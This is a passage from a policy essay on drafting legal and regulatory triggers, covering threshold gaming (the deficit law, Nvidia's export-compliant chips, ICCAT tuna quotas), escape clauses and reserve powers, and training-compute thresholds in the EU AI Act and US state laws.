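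The drafter also has to limit rebuttals, because if any expert's doubts are enough to block action, meeting the numerical threshold doesn't settle whether to act. The clause should restrict the grounds for rebuttal, set a deadline of perhaps five days, and give the decision to someone other than the party bound by the clause. It should also specify what happens until that decision is made. If the action starts immediately and stops only after a successful rebuttal, the bound party gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. That works for sending nurses, who can be recalled, but it is harder to justify for an irreversible action.

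### A duty to publish reasons

When no number is available, the drafter can keep the standard and require whoever applies it to explain each decision. WHO has moved in this direction. According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*, committee statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards.

The change was clearest during the mpox outbreak of 2022. The committee openly discussed all three criteria, disagreed about them, and advised against a declaration at its first meeting. After the second meeting, the Director-General declared an emergency on his own assessment that the event met the criteria. It was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration. But when WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, its statement contained no similar discussion of the criteria. The longer statements may also be partly due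 to the public attention that COVID-19 and mpox attracted. They don't prove that the decisions became more consistent.

Explaining a decision takes more than listing the considerations behind it. When Africa's disease control agency declared a continental emergency over mpox in 2024, its advisory group reportedly considered severity, transmission, vaccines, public concern and politics, among other things. But *From PHEIC to PHECs* points out that the agency did not disclose how the group weighed them or whether it decided by majority or consensus. Without that information, outsiders could not use the decision to predict the next one.

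The body should have to answer each criterion and give its evidence, whether or not it makes a declaration. It should also have to state what new evidence would change its answer. If the Ebola committee had written in June 2019 that it would recommend a declaration after a confirmed case in Goma, WHO would have had a precise trigger a month before it needed one.

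## Preventing actors from stopping just below the line

Replays and simulations work well for testing triggers on droughts and storms, which aren't affected by the threshold. But people and companies may change their behavior once a threshold affects them, so a trigger can pass every test on past events and still fail once in force.

Actors have the most reason to stop just below the line when crossing it costs a lump sum. Suppose a law requires safety inspections costing $30,000 a year at any plant that stores 100 tonnes or more of a dangerous chemical, and each tonne of storage is worth $2,000 a year to the owner. An owner who would otherwise store 110 tonnes can cut back to just under 100, which loses about $20,000 and saves $30,000. At 115 tonnes the loss equals the saving, so every owner who would otherwise store between 100 and 115 tonnes gains by staying just under 100.

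| Tonnes stored | Plants without the law | Plants with the law |
|---|---|---|
| **90 to 95** | 20 | 20 |
| **95 to 100** | 20 | 80 |
| **100 to 105** | 20 | 0 |
| **105 to 110** | 20 | 0 |
| **110 to 115** | 20 | 0 |
| **115 to 120** | 20 | 20 |

A cluster of cases just under the line, with a gap just above it, is a sign that actors are avoiding the trigger. Economists call this bunching. Here 60 plants have moved to just under the line. Together they store about 7 percent less than before, and nobody inspects them. When a trigger binds only one government or a few companies, there are too few cases to form a cluster, but an observer can check whether the same actor keeps landing just under the line.

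Owners can get just below the line by storing less. They can also lower only the measured quantity. If inspectors count stocks on 31 December, an owner can delay a delivery until 2 January. Or they can change the forecast or the accounts, for instance by estimating next year's storage at 98 tonnes or assigning some of it to a separate company. The cluster of owners just below the line looks much the same in each case, but only storing less makes anyone safer.

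### The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act

The US Congress and two presidents did all of these things in the late 1980s. In December 1985, with the federal deficit at $212 billion, Congress passed a law that required the deficit to fall in yearly steps to zero by fiscal year 1991. (A US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends.) The law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, left Congress and the president to agree on how to reduce the deficit. If they failed, automatic spending cuts would follow.

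The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes the procedure. Each August, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, forecast the deficit for the coming year. In October they updated the forecast for new laws but kept August's economic assumptions. If the forecast exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the president had to order cuts to remove the whole excess, half from defense and half from other programs.

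The law exempted Social Security and many other programs, and it could be suspended in a war or recession. The cuts were mainly a threat. "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester," Gramm said later, using the official name for the cuts.

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The targets and deficits come from *Budget Process* (1996), testimony by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The cuts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

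| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1986** | 171.9 | | 221 | 11.7, carried out in full |
| **1987** | 144 | | 150 | None |
| **1988** | 108 | 144 | 155 | 20.0, replaced by a budget deal |
| **1989** | 72 | 136 | 152 | None |
| **1990** | 36 | 100 | 221 | 16.1, later reduced to about 4.6 |
| **1991** | 0 | 64 | 269 | Targets replaced in 1990 |
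| **1992** | | 28 | 290 | |
| **1993** | | 0 | 255 | |

The deficit exceeded the target every year. The $10 billion margin was meant to allow for errors, but it created a lump sum like the one in the chemical example. A forecast exactly $10 billion over the target led to no cuts, while a slightly higher one led to cuts of more than $10 billion. Congress and the White House therefore aimed at the trigger instead of the target. The official forecast was $3 billion below the trigger for 1987 and $0.5 billion below it for 1989.

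### Changing the deficit, the dates and the forecast

The response included some real savings. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the budget deal for fiscal 1988 saved $34 billion, more than the automatic cuts it replaced would have. The Minneapolis Fed judged that the targets had restrained spending, though it expected the government to work harder to escape them. The Los Angeles Times column *Budget Reality Still Proving Elusive* gave more credit to Congress's 1985 decision to reject future increases in defense spending.

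Other savings came only from changing the date of a payment. In 1989 the Pentagon moved a payday from 1 October to 29 September, and the government paid farmers some of their crop support early. These changes moved $4 billion from the 1990 deficit to the 1989 deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989). By then nothing could trigger cuts for fiscal 1989, because the law required a check of each year's forecast in October but no later check of the actual deficit.

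The government also had to pay to rescue failed savings and loan institutions. It spent up to $20 billion before fiscal 1989 ended and arranged for a specially created agency outside the budget to borrow another $30 billion. The Congressional Budget Office noted that its deficit projections for 1990 and 1991 effectively excluded that $30 billion.

The forecasts were optimistic. President Reagan's budget for 1988 projected a deficit of $107.8 billion, just under the $108 billion target, while the Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of President's Budget* (1987) estimated $134.4 billion under the same policies. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that most of the difference came from the White House's more optimistic economic assumptions. In the autumn of 1988, OMB's deficit forecast for fiscal 1989 was just under the $146 billion trigger. By January it had risen to $161 billion, but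 the increase had no consequences under the law.

A forecast can be wrong without anyone having gamed it. OMB's deficit estimates for fiscal 1991 ranged from $100.5 billion to $310.3 billion, and GAO's *Budget Issues* attributes part of the error to events nobody could have anticipated, such as the full consequences of the Gulf War. But Reischauer (1991), then director of CBO, told Congress that optimistic assumptions and creative accounting had helped both branches "pretend" that the fiscal 1990 deficit, which reached about $220 billion, would come close to $100 billion.

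### Why Congress replaced the targets

The original law had the head of GAO review the two forecasts and trigger the cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress could remove him, so he could not exercise executive power. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the director of OMB. This solved the constitutional problem, but the director worked for the president, who wanted to avoid the cuts. A company that assesses the dangers of its own AI models has a similar conflict of interest.

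The 1987 law also raised the deficit target for fiscal 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed a balanced budget by two years. Congress raised the target when the old one was about to constrain the budget. A month earlier, the official deficit forecast had been $45 billion above it.

The threatened cuts never stayed at a useful size. In 1989 agencies mostly ignored the order to cut $16 billion because they expected Congress to cancel it, and OMB's director suggested that the cuts might be better than the deficit bill Congress was writing. A year later the law called for $83 billion in cuts, about a third of non-exempt defense and other spending. Reischauer credits that threat with helping to keep negotiators at the table until they agreed on nearly $500 billion in savings over five years.

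The same deal replaced the deficit targets with the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which required Congress to keep annual appropriations under a cap and offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. A weaker economy alone could no longer put Congress in breach of the limits. The limits covered several years, so moving a payday by a few days no longer helped much. Capped spending fell from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1990 to 7.2 percent in 1996, according to GAO, though the end of the Cold War surely made this easier.

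The new rules were more successful partly because they required less. They did not limit the growth of existing benefits such as Medicare, which caused much of the long-term problem. Congress could also still cancel the automatic cuts. In 2000 it avoided $10.5 billion of them by resetting the running total of unfunded costs from new laws to zero.

### The chip just under the limit

A company can respond to a technical limit much faster than Congress changed its accounts. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, on the grounds that they could have military uses. According to eeNews Europe, the limit had two parts, which were exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once.

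By 8 November, about a month later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had confirmed it was making a new chip for Chinese customers, the A800. A Chinese distributor listed its connection speed as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the restricted A100. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" (Euronews, 2022). The company had warned in August that restrictions threatened $400 million in quarterly sales, so it had a motive and time to prepare. Fortune (2023) describes a similar change to Nvidia's next chip, the H100.

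Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence because the rule only covered chips that met both the processor and the connection-speed conditions. Nvidia therefore slowed the connection and left the processor unchanged. The limit had some effect, since Chinese buyers got a somewhat worse product, but they could still use it to train advanced AI.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, rewrote the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection speed and relied on total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, so slowing the connection doesn't reduce the score. The old limit of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers becomes 4,800 on this scale.

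The Bureau also added performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area. Otherwise a buyer could get the same power from a larger number of small chips, each below the limit on total performance. Export Compliance Daily reports that in one intermediate band, a chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 falls under the controls if its density is at least 1.6. The Bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

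These limits are a standing licence requirement, not an emergency measure, but they show how quickly a fixed line can become outdated when the people it constrains can redesign the product. The A800 appeared within about a month, while the new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, more than a year after the first. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, and in April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for that chip too.

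### Red lines between states

Governments do the same with each other's threats. The political scientist Dan Altman argues that governments look for weaknesses in a red line and work around it. He considers red lines vulnerable to this when they are arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

An arbitrary line has no obvious reason to be where it is, so a small step past it hardly seems worth a war. An imprecise line leaves a zone where both sides can claim to be in the right. A state can cross an unverifiable line and deny it, as Russia did in 2014 when it sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea. An incomplete line lets a state seek the same gain without crossing it, as the Soviet Union did in 1948 when it closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, and the Soviets would have had to shoot down unarmed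 planes to stop them.

The 2022 chip limit was incomplete in this sense because it did not cover fast processors with slower connections. The deficit law was also incomplete because it didn't count borrowing outside the budget and nobody could verify a forecast before the October deadline.

Arbitrariness should matter less in domestic law, because a court can enforce a limit of 100 tonnes even if 98 would have been just as sensible, whereas a government has to decide whether one more kilometer is worth fighting over. Arbitrariness matters more when the party bound by the limit can change it, since nobody could explain why a deficit of $108 billion was acceptable and one of $144 billion was not. Replacing a vague phrase with a number makes the line more precise but often more arbitrary.

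### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to replace the lump sum with a graduated duty. If the owners in the chemical example had to spend $1,000 on safety work for each tonne above 100, cutting back by a tonne would cost them $2,000 and save $1,000, so they would not cut back just to avoid the duty. The deficit law could have required cutting only the part of the deficit above the trigger, which would have meant cuts of $6 billion in fiscal 1990 instead of $16 billion. The 2023 chip rule sets a milder duty for some chips by letting their exporters use a notification procedure, according to Mondaq.

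Some actions, such as closing a dam, can't be graduated. Steps are a compromise. With a $10,000 duty at each of 100, 110 and 120 tonnes, owners would still bunch under every step, but none would gain by cutting back more than 5 tonnes. Those just under the higher steps would also already have some duties.

A trigger is harder to avoid if it uses several indicators and any one of them is enough to fire it. If all of them must be met, as in the 2022 chip rule, an actor can avoid the trigger by changing whichever indicator is easiest to change. Letting any one indicator fire the trigger does cause more false alarms. Five independent indicators that each fire wrongly in 2 percent of years will together produce a false alarm in almost 10 percent of years.

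A regulator can also keep part of the test secret. Suppose the chemical law allows an inspection threshold anywhere between 80 and 100 tonnes, and an official draws the year's threshold at random after owners have reported their stocks. Each tonne an owner removes within that range cuts the chance of an inspection by 5 percentage points, which saves $1,500 on average. The tonne is worth $2,000, so the owner no longer gains by cutting back.

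The range has to be wide enough for this to work. If it ran only from 90 to 100, each tonne removed would save $3,000 on average, and owners would bunch just under 90 instead. But with the wider range, a plant storing 90 tonnes has an even chance of an inspection that the original law would not have required. Keeping the threshold secret also makes the trigger less transparent and therefore less credible. People should be able to know in advance what they can be punished for, so a secret threshold is easier to justify for deciding whom to inspect than for imposing penalties. The official could give the number to an independent auditor beforehand and publish it afterwards.

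Anti-avoidance wording is aimed at actors who split their holdings between accounts or reduce them just before a reporting date. The chemical law could require all stocks under common ownership to be added together, and use the year's highest daily figure instead of the figure on 31 December. Rules like these are fairly precise, but they cover only the tricks the drafter has thought of.

A broader clause can cover any arrangement made mainly to stay below the line. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. The drawback is that someone has to judge motives, and US tax officials have seized money from small businesses that had innocent reasons for making small deposits. A motive test would also have worked badly against Nvidia's A800 chip, because Nvidia openly designed it to comply, and a company should usually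 be able to rely on a published limit.

None of this prevents an optimistic forecast. For that, the drafter should assign the forecasting to someone who gains nothing from the result and require a later correction for any error. If the deficit law had added each year's overshoot to the next year's required cuts, an optimistic estimate would only have postponed the cuts. But a government would also have to make up for an honest mistake, perhaps during a recession. A later correction is no use if the forecast concerned a disaster that has already happened.

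The last remedy is to change the line quickly once people have found a way around it. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, recommends dynamic thresholds for laws based on the computing power used to train a model. An agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can, but companies may then spend years designing a product that becomes illegal just before it goes on sale. A notice period would help them, but it would also give them time to sell what the new limit was meant to stop.

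Fast revision can also weaken a limit, as it did in 1987. A drafter could let an agency tighten the threshold at short notice but delay any loosening by a year. Under that rule, the $108 billion target would have stayed in force for fiscal 1988, and Congress would have faced about $45 billion of automatic cuts. Congress might well have repealed the delay too, but it would have had to do so openly.

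## Providing for events the clause did not foresee

A legislature can revise a threshold once people have found a way around it, but an event nobody thought of may have no threshold to revise. A drafter can prepare for such events by adding general words to a list or by giving somebody a limited power to respond to whatever happens. The clause can also allow a small step immediately and leave the rest to a vote, let the bound party break the rule if it accepts a penalty, or expire on a fixed date. Most of these devices give somebody more discretion, which that person can misuse.

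### General words after a list

The easiest provision to write is a phrase such as "or any event of comparable severity", but a court or committee must later decide what is comparable.

Courts often read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed. Lawyers call this *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". In 1931 the US Supreme Court decided that a law against moving stolen vehicles between states did not cover an aeroplane. The law listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the court read them as covering only vehicles that run on land. In 2015 it held that a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard had not destroyed a "tangible object", because the law used that phrase alongside "record" and "document".

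Courts don't always do this. In 2008 the same court held that "any other law enforcement officer" included prison staff, even though the phrase followed a mention of customs and excise officers. A drafter who wants the broad reading should therefore state in what respect events must be comparable. People can argue for months about whether a long power failure is comparable to an epidemic, but they have much less to argue about if the clause covers "any event, whatever its cause, that kills at least 100 people in a month".

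General wording can also let an event qualify without meeting the precise trigger written for it. If a fund pays for twenty Nipah deaths or for any comparable event, a government with twelve deaths will argue that its outbreak is comparable. Courts often let a specific provision prevail over a general one, but it is safer to state that a listed event can qualify only under its own threshold.

### A reserve power, or a small step and a vote

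A drafter who can't describe the event can limit the response instead. A reserve power lets a named body respond to events the text doesn't cover, within set limits. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations on almost any subject if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either house of Parliament hasn't approved them within seven days of ministers presenting them.

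A reserve power over money works in much the same way, and the pandemic facility's cash window was an example. Gavi's fund also limits how much can go to each use. Madhav and colleagues report that 80 percent of it is for buying vaccines against dangerous pathogens for which Gavi has no program. The other 20 percent can go to outbreaks that have a high WHO grade and need vaccination, or that threaten routine immunization. These outbreaks therefore can't use up the money for a new disease. The drawback of any such reserve is that money sits idle and countries can't count on receiving it.

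Another option is to authorize a small step immediately and require a vote on anything further. Suppose a full response has a benefit (B) of 100 if the danger is real and a loss (C) of 100 if it is not. Under the formula C/(B + C), the response is justified when the danger is more than 50 percent likely. A first step with a benefit of 45 and a loss of 5 is justified above 10 percent, so an agency could take it on evidence too weak to justify the full response.

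The drafter also has to decide whether the action lapses or continues if nobody votes, because the side that the default favors only has to delay the vote. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes their use. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations in Libya past that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". A first step can also make the next one hard to refuse, for example when soldiers have already arrived or a hospital is half built.

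### The price of breaking a rule

Sometimes the only condition for using an escape clause is accepting a penalty. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled this in 1992 and developed the idea in *Why Do Institutions Matter* (2003). In the model, a government wants people to believe its promise of low inflation, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still override the banker, but doing so carries a fixed penalty, such as lost popularity.

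Suppose a government loses x² if it follows the rule through a shock of size x, and 4 if it overrides the rule. It follows the rule in a shock of 1, because it loses only 1 by doing so. It overrides the rule in a shock of 3, because following it would mean a loss of 9. The government overrides the rule only for shocks above 2, where x² exceeds 4. This decision depends on the size of the shock and not on its cause, so the drafter doesn't have to foresee what the shock will be.

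On these numbers alone, the best override cost would be zero, because the government could then avoid every loss. A cost is worthwhile only because it makes the promise credible. People who expect inflation build it into wages in advance. Suppose credibility is worth 2 a year, but only if the government keeps the rule in ordinary years. In a hypothetical century, 90 years bring a shock of 1, nine a shock of 3, and one a shock of 10.

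| Override cost | Years in which the government breaks the rule | Losses and override costs | Value of credibility | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| **4** | 10 | 130 | 200 | +70 |
| **50** | 1 | 221 | 200 | −21 |
| **200** | 0 | 271 | 200 | −71 |

If the penalty for overriding the rule is 0.5, the government overrides it every year and nobody believes the promise. If the penalty is 200, the government follows the rule even through the shock of 10 and loses 100. The best penalty would be just above 1, enough to make the government keep the rule in ordinary years. But nobody knows the size of an ordinary shock that precisely, and a penalty slightly too low destroys all credibility, so it makes sense to set it somewhat higher.

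A very high cost of reneging may also stop anyone from making the commitment. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes this cost as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the banker. When a shock of 3 arrives, the banker can adjust policy by 1, which leaves a gap of 2 and a loss of 4, and the government then has nothing to gain by overriding. So an escape clause that nobody has ever used may still change how people apply the rule.

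Someone has to impose the penalty for overriding, and Lohmann argues that an audience does. Voters can remove a government, but most can't tell a good excuse from a bad one, while specialists can tell but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank had both audiences. Voters were ready to punish a government that let inflation run out of control. From 1973, the bank announced a money-supply target every year, regularly missed it, explained why to the specialists, and kept its reputation. A drafter could copy this by requiring whoever uses the escape clause to give reasons to an expert body and then face a public vote.

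An escape clause can also bring about the crisis it was meant for. If investors expect a government to use its right to devalue, they sell the currency, and defending it may become so expensive that the government does devalue.

### When a fishing rule leaves its simulated range

Some fisheries commissions now set catch limits with a formula that scientists have tested on simulated fish populations. The members also agree in advance which observations, called exceptional circumstances, would show that the real population has left the simulated range, and what happens then. The practice may spread to the Pacific, where a proposal before the IATTC, a tuna commission, makes exceptional circumstances one of three elements of its procedure for bluefin.

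The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas adopted a protocol that sets catch limits for Atlantic bluefin by formula (ICCAT 2023). Every three years, scientists combine five measures of abundance for the western Atlantic and five for the east, such as counts of larvae and catch rates. The formula sets each area's catch limit as a fixed share of the fish these measures indicate, or a smaller share if fish are scarce. A limit normally can't rise by more than 20 percent or fall by more than 35 percent at a time.

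Scientists tested the formula with 48 models of the fish and the fishery, running each model 48 times over 30 simulated years. ICCAT wanted at least a 60 percent chance that each stock would be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, and no more than a 15 percent chance that either would fall to a dangerously low level. Under the protocol, any of the following counts as an exceptional circumstance.

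| What scientists check | What is exceptional |
|---|---|
| **Abundance** | The combined measure for either area is outside the range that held 95 percent of the simulated values |
| **New studies** | Accepted evidence shows the fish or the fishery in a state that the simulations did not treat as plausible, and this would meaningfully affect the catch limit |
| **Missing data** | Three or more of the ten measures are missing in one year, or two or more for at least two years running |
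| **Catch** | The catch in either area is 20 percent or more above the formula's limit |

Scientists check for exceptional circumstances every year. If they find one, they decide whether it makes the formula unsafe to use. If it doesn't, the catch limit stays in force. If it does, they advise ICCAT on next year's limit and on whether to adjust or replace the formula, and the members decide. If the scientists have advised that a decline calls for action but the members can't agree on any, the limit falls by 10 percent, so members can't block a cut just by failing to agree.

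The formula already lowers the catch when fish become scarce, but its safety depends on simulations that may stop matching conditions at sea. The protocol adds a second trigger, which defines when people should stop relying on those simulations.

The first response to an exceptional circumstance is a review because many alarms will be false. Each range holds 95 percent of simulated values, so even if the simulations were perfect and all readings were independent, at least one of the two combined measures would fall outside its range in almost 10 percent of years and in about 26 percent of three-year periods.

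An unexpectedly good reading can also be a reason for distrust. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), scientists found that a catch-rate index for southern bluefin tuna was at the outer edge of its simulated range. They saw little danger to the fish, since the data pointed to a healthy stock. But fishing boats were covering less of the ocean than before, which may have distorted the index, and the high reading strongly affected the recommended catch.

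### The tuna protocol under pressure

A similar question arose under ICCAT's protocol in 2025, when scientists had a new estimate of the western bluefin population. *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), a post on the fishing blog One Angler's Voyage, quotes the scientists' description of the method. They compared DNA from about 9,000 adults and 4,000 larvae and found 56 parent-offspring pairs. The fewer pairs in samples of that size, the larger the population is likely to be.

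The estimate was within the simulated range but higher than the values in most of the models. When scientists added it to the models, the median estimate of the western stock's size in 2016 rose from about 70 percent to about 100 percent of the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, according to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*.

Scientists could not agree whether the simulations had treated this state as plausible. They left the question open at a meeting in April (ICCAT, 2025) and still disagreed later in the year. So they gave the members two possible limits for the west, 2,568 tonnes from the adopted formula and 2,963 tonnes from a revised version.

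The members set the limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, which was higher than either figure and exactly 20 percent above the one from the adopted formula (ICCAT, 2025). They pointed out that a catch of up to 120 percent of the formula's figure was not an exceptional circumstance. But that tolerance was for fleets that caught too much, and according to a footnote to the protocol, such an excess could still do harm. ICCAT treated the tolerance as a target, much as Congress had treated the $10 billion margin in the deficit law.

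The adopted formula would have cut the previous limit by about 6 percent. In its press release, ICCAT (2025) instead announced a 13 percent increase "based on the current management procedure". Conservation groups put the increase at 17 percent, apparently counting another 100 tonnes that the US and Canada may catch near the boundary with the eastern area. They also objected that the scientists had revised the formula before deciding whether the circumstances were exceptional.

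The larger catch may do no harm, since the new evidence pointed to more fish. But the decision left no margin for error. In 2024 the western catch was about 9 percent over the limit, well within the tolerance. The same overshoot would now be an exceptional circumstance, because ICCAT also decided that any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes would count as one.

In January 2026 the United States announced that it would stop counting recreational catches against its quota. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches of western Atlantic* (2026) shows that Canada, the European Union and Japan objected. The EU warned that the change would lead to exceptional circumstances. Japan put the 2024 American recreational catch at 451 tonnes. If anglers caught that much again and all other fishing used up the quotas, the western catch would be about 38 percent above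 the formula's figure. ICCAT's secretariat disagreed with the American interpretation but said it had no authority to interpret the rules.

An older ICCAT protocol, for North Atlantic albacore, has caused less trouble. According to ICCAT's *North Atlantic Albacore Management Strategy Evaluation*, scientists check it every year and had not invoked it as of July 2025. That procedure has a ceiling of 50,000 tonnes, and ICCAT raised the albacore limit to exactly that amount in 2026. But a protocol can look reliable for years because nobody has had a strong reason to break it, and the members may not have wanted much more than the ceiling allowed. Orain's *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten* (2026) reports that Spain could carry over about 5,600 tonnes it had not caught.

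### Expiry and scheduled revision

A review date limits how long people can keep using a clause whose assumptions have failed. ICCAT must review the bluefin formula by 2028 and every six years after that. An expiry date puts more pressure on the parties, because the clause ends unless somebody renews it. A drafter can also let an agency revise part of the text between reviews, as the EU has done for a threshold in its AI law.

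The parties have to bargain again each time a clause expires, and those who would gain from having no clause can stall. The seven Colorado River states could not agree on a replacement for the expiring guidelines. A drafter should specify what applies if the talks fail, such as the old schedule with deeper cuts.

Renewal can also become a formality. Britain's income tax is legally temporary, and Parliament has renewed it every year since the nineteenth century. Expiry works best when conditions change slowly, and it does not help when a surprise comes soon after a renewal.

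### Whether limits keep a general power small

The strongest objection to a general clause is that it makes the precise triggers unnecessary. People agree to a trigger because they know what it covers. A donor may agree to pay after twenty Nipah deaths, and an AI developer may agree to stop if its model can help an amateur make a weapon. If an official can also act on "any comparable danger", the donor and the developer are bound to things they never accepted.

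Defenders of reserve powers reply that limits on time, size and renewal keep the power small, and that people can agree to a maximum loss even from events they haven't imagined. This is a good answer only if the limits cover repeated use. For example, a power to spend $10 million over 30 days, renewable without limit, allows about $120 million of spending a year.

Renewal is a weak limit when the person using the power also decides whether to renew it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Under South Africa's stricter constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent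 of the members.

But officials can avoid a strict power by using a looser one. When COVID-19 reached South Africa, the government declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it a month at a time, and it lasted two years. Britain's government imposed its first lockdown under public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, which would have required Parliament's approval sooner. Ministers argued that they had enough warning to pass a new act for the other powers they needed.

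So the reply to the objection holds only if officials have no easier way to take the same action, and if someone other than those officials decides whether to renew the power. Even then, a time limit does little to restrain an irreversible action. An official with a 30-day power to slaughter cattle could destroy a country's herds in the first week. A drafter should leave such actions out of the reserve power, even though officials will then have to wait for the legislature before responding to some surprises.

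## Using training compute as a trigger in AI law

When lawmakers began to regulate the most powerful AI models, nobody could list all the harm those models might do, and tests for dangerous abilities were immature. Lawmakers instead chose a trigger they could count: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

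Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Outsiders can estimate a model's total if they know its size and how much text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a fragment of text). A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

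More compute has generally produced more capable models, as scaling laws describe. This makes a compute threshold fairly hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips could confirm how much compute a developer used without revealing trade secrets. Small developers mostly stay below the threshold because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros.

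A model's training compute can also be known before there is a model to test. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold.

### The laws at the end of 2026

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption, like the thresholds in American merger law. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

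A provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training compute would lead one to expect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end once the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the compute threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

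In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the US government about their training plans, safety tests and how they protected the finished model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, so the trigger may never have fired on a finished model.

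California's legislature used the same number in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which covered models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, asking whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the number but imposed lighter duties. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach.

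| Law | Training compute | Additional test or route | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Executive Order 14110** | Over 10^26 | Lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **EU AI Act** | Over 10^25 | Commission can designate models below the line | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| **California SB 53** | Over 10^26 | Fullest duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
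| **New York RAISE Act** | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The revenue test measures whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with whether its model is dangerous. It keeps the number of fully regulated companies small even when training becomes cheap. But a start-up with billions in investment and almost no revenue could train a model as powerful as any other and face only California's lighter duties.

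California's law counts "integer or floating-point" operations, while the EU's counts only floating-point ones. Under a literal reading of the EU text, a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic would have a count of zero. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but Heim and Koessler point out that this could change.

### Too many models above the line

About 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by April 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 103 to 306. For the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use, they forecast between 45 and 148.

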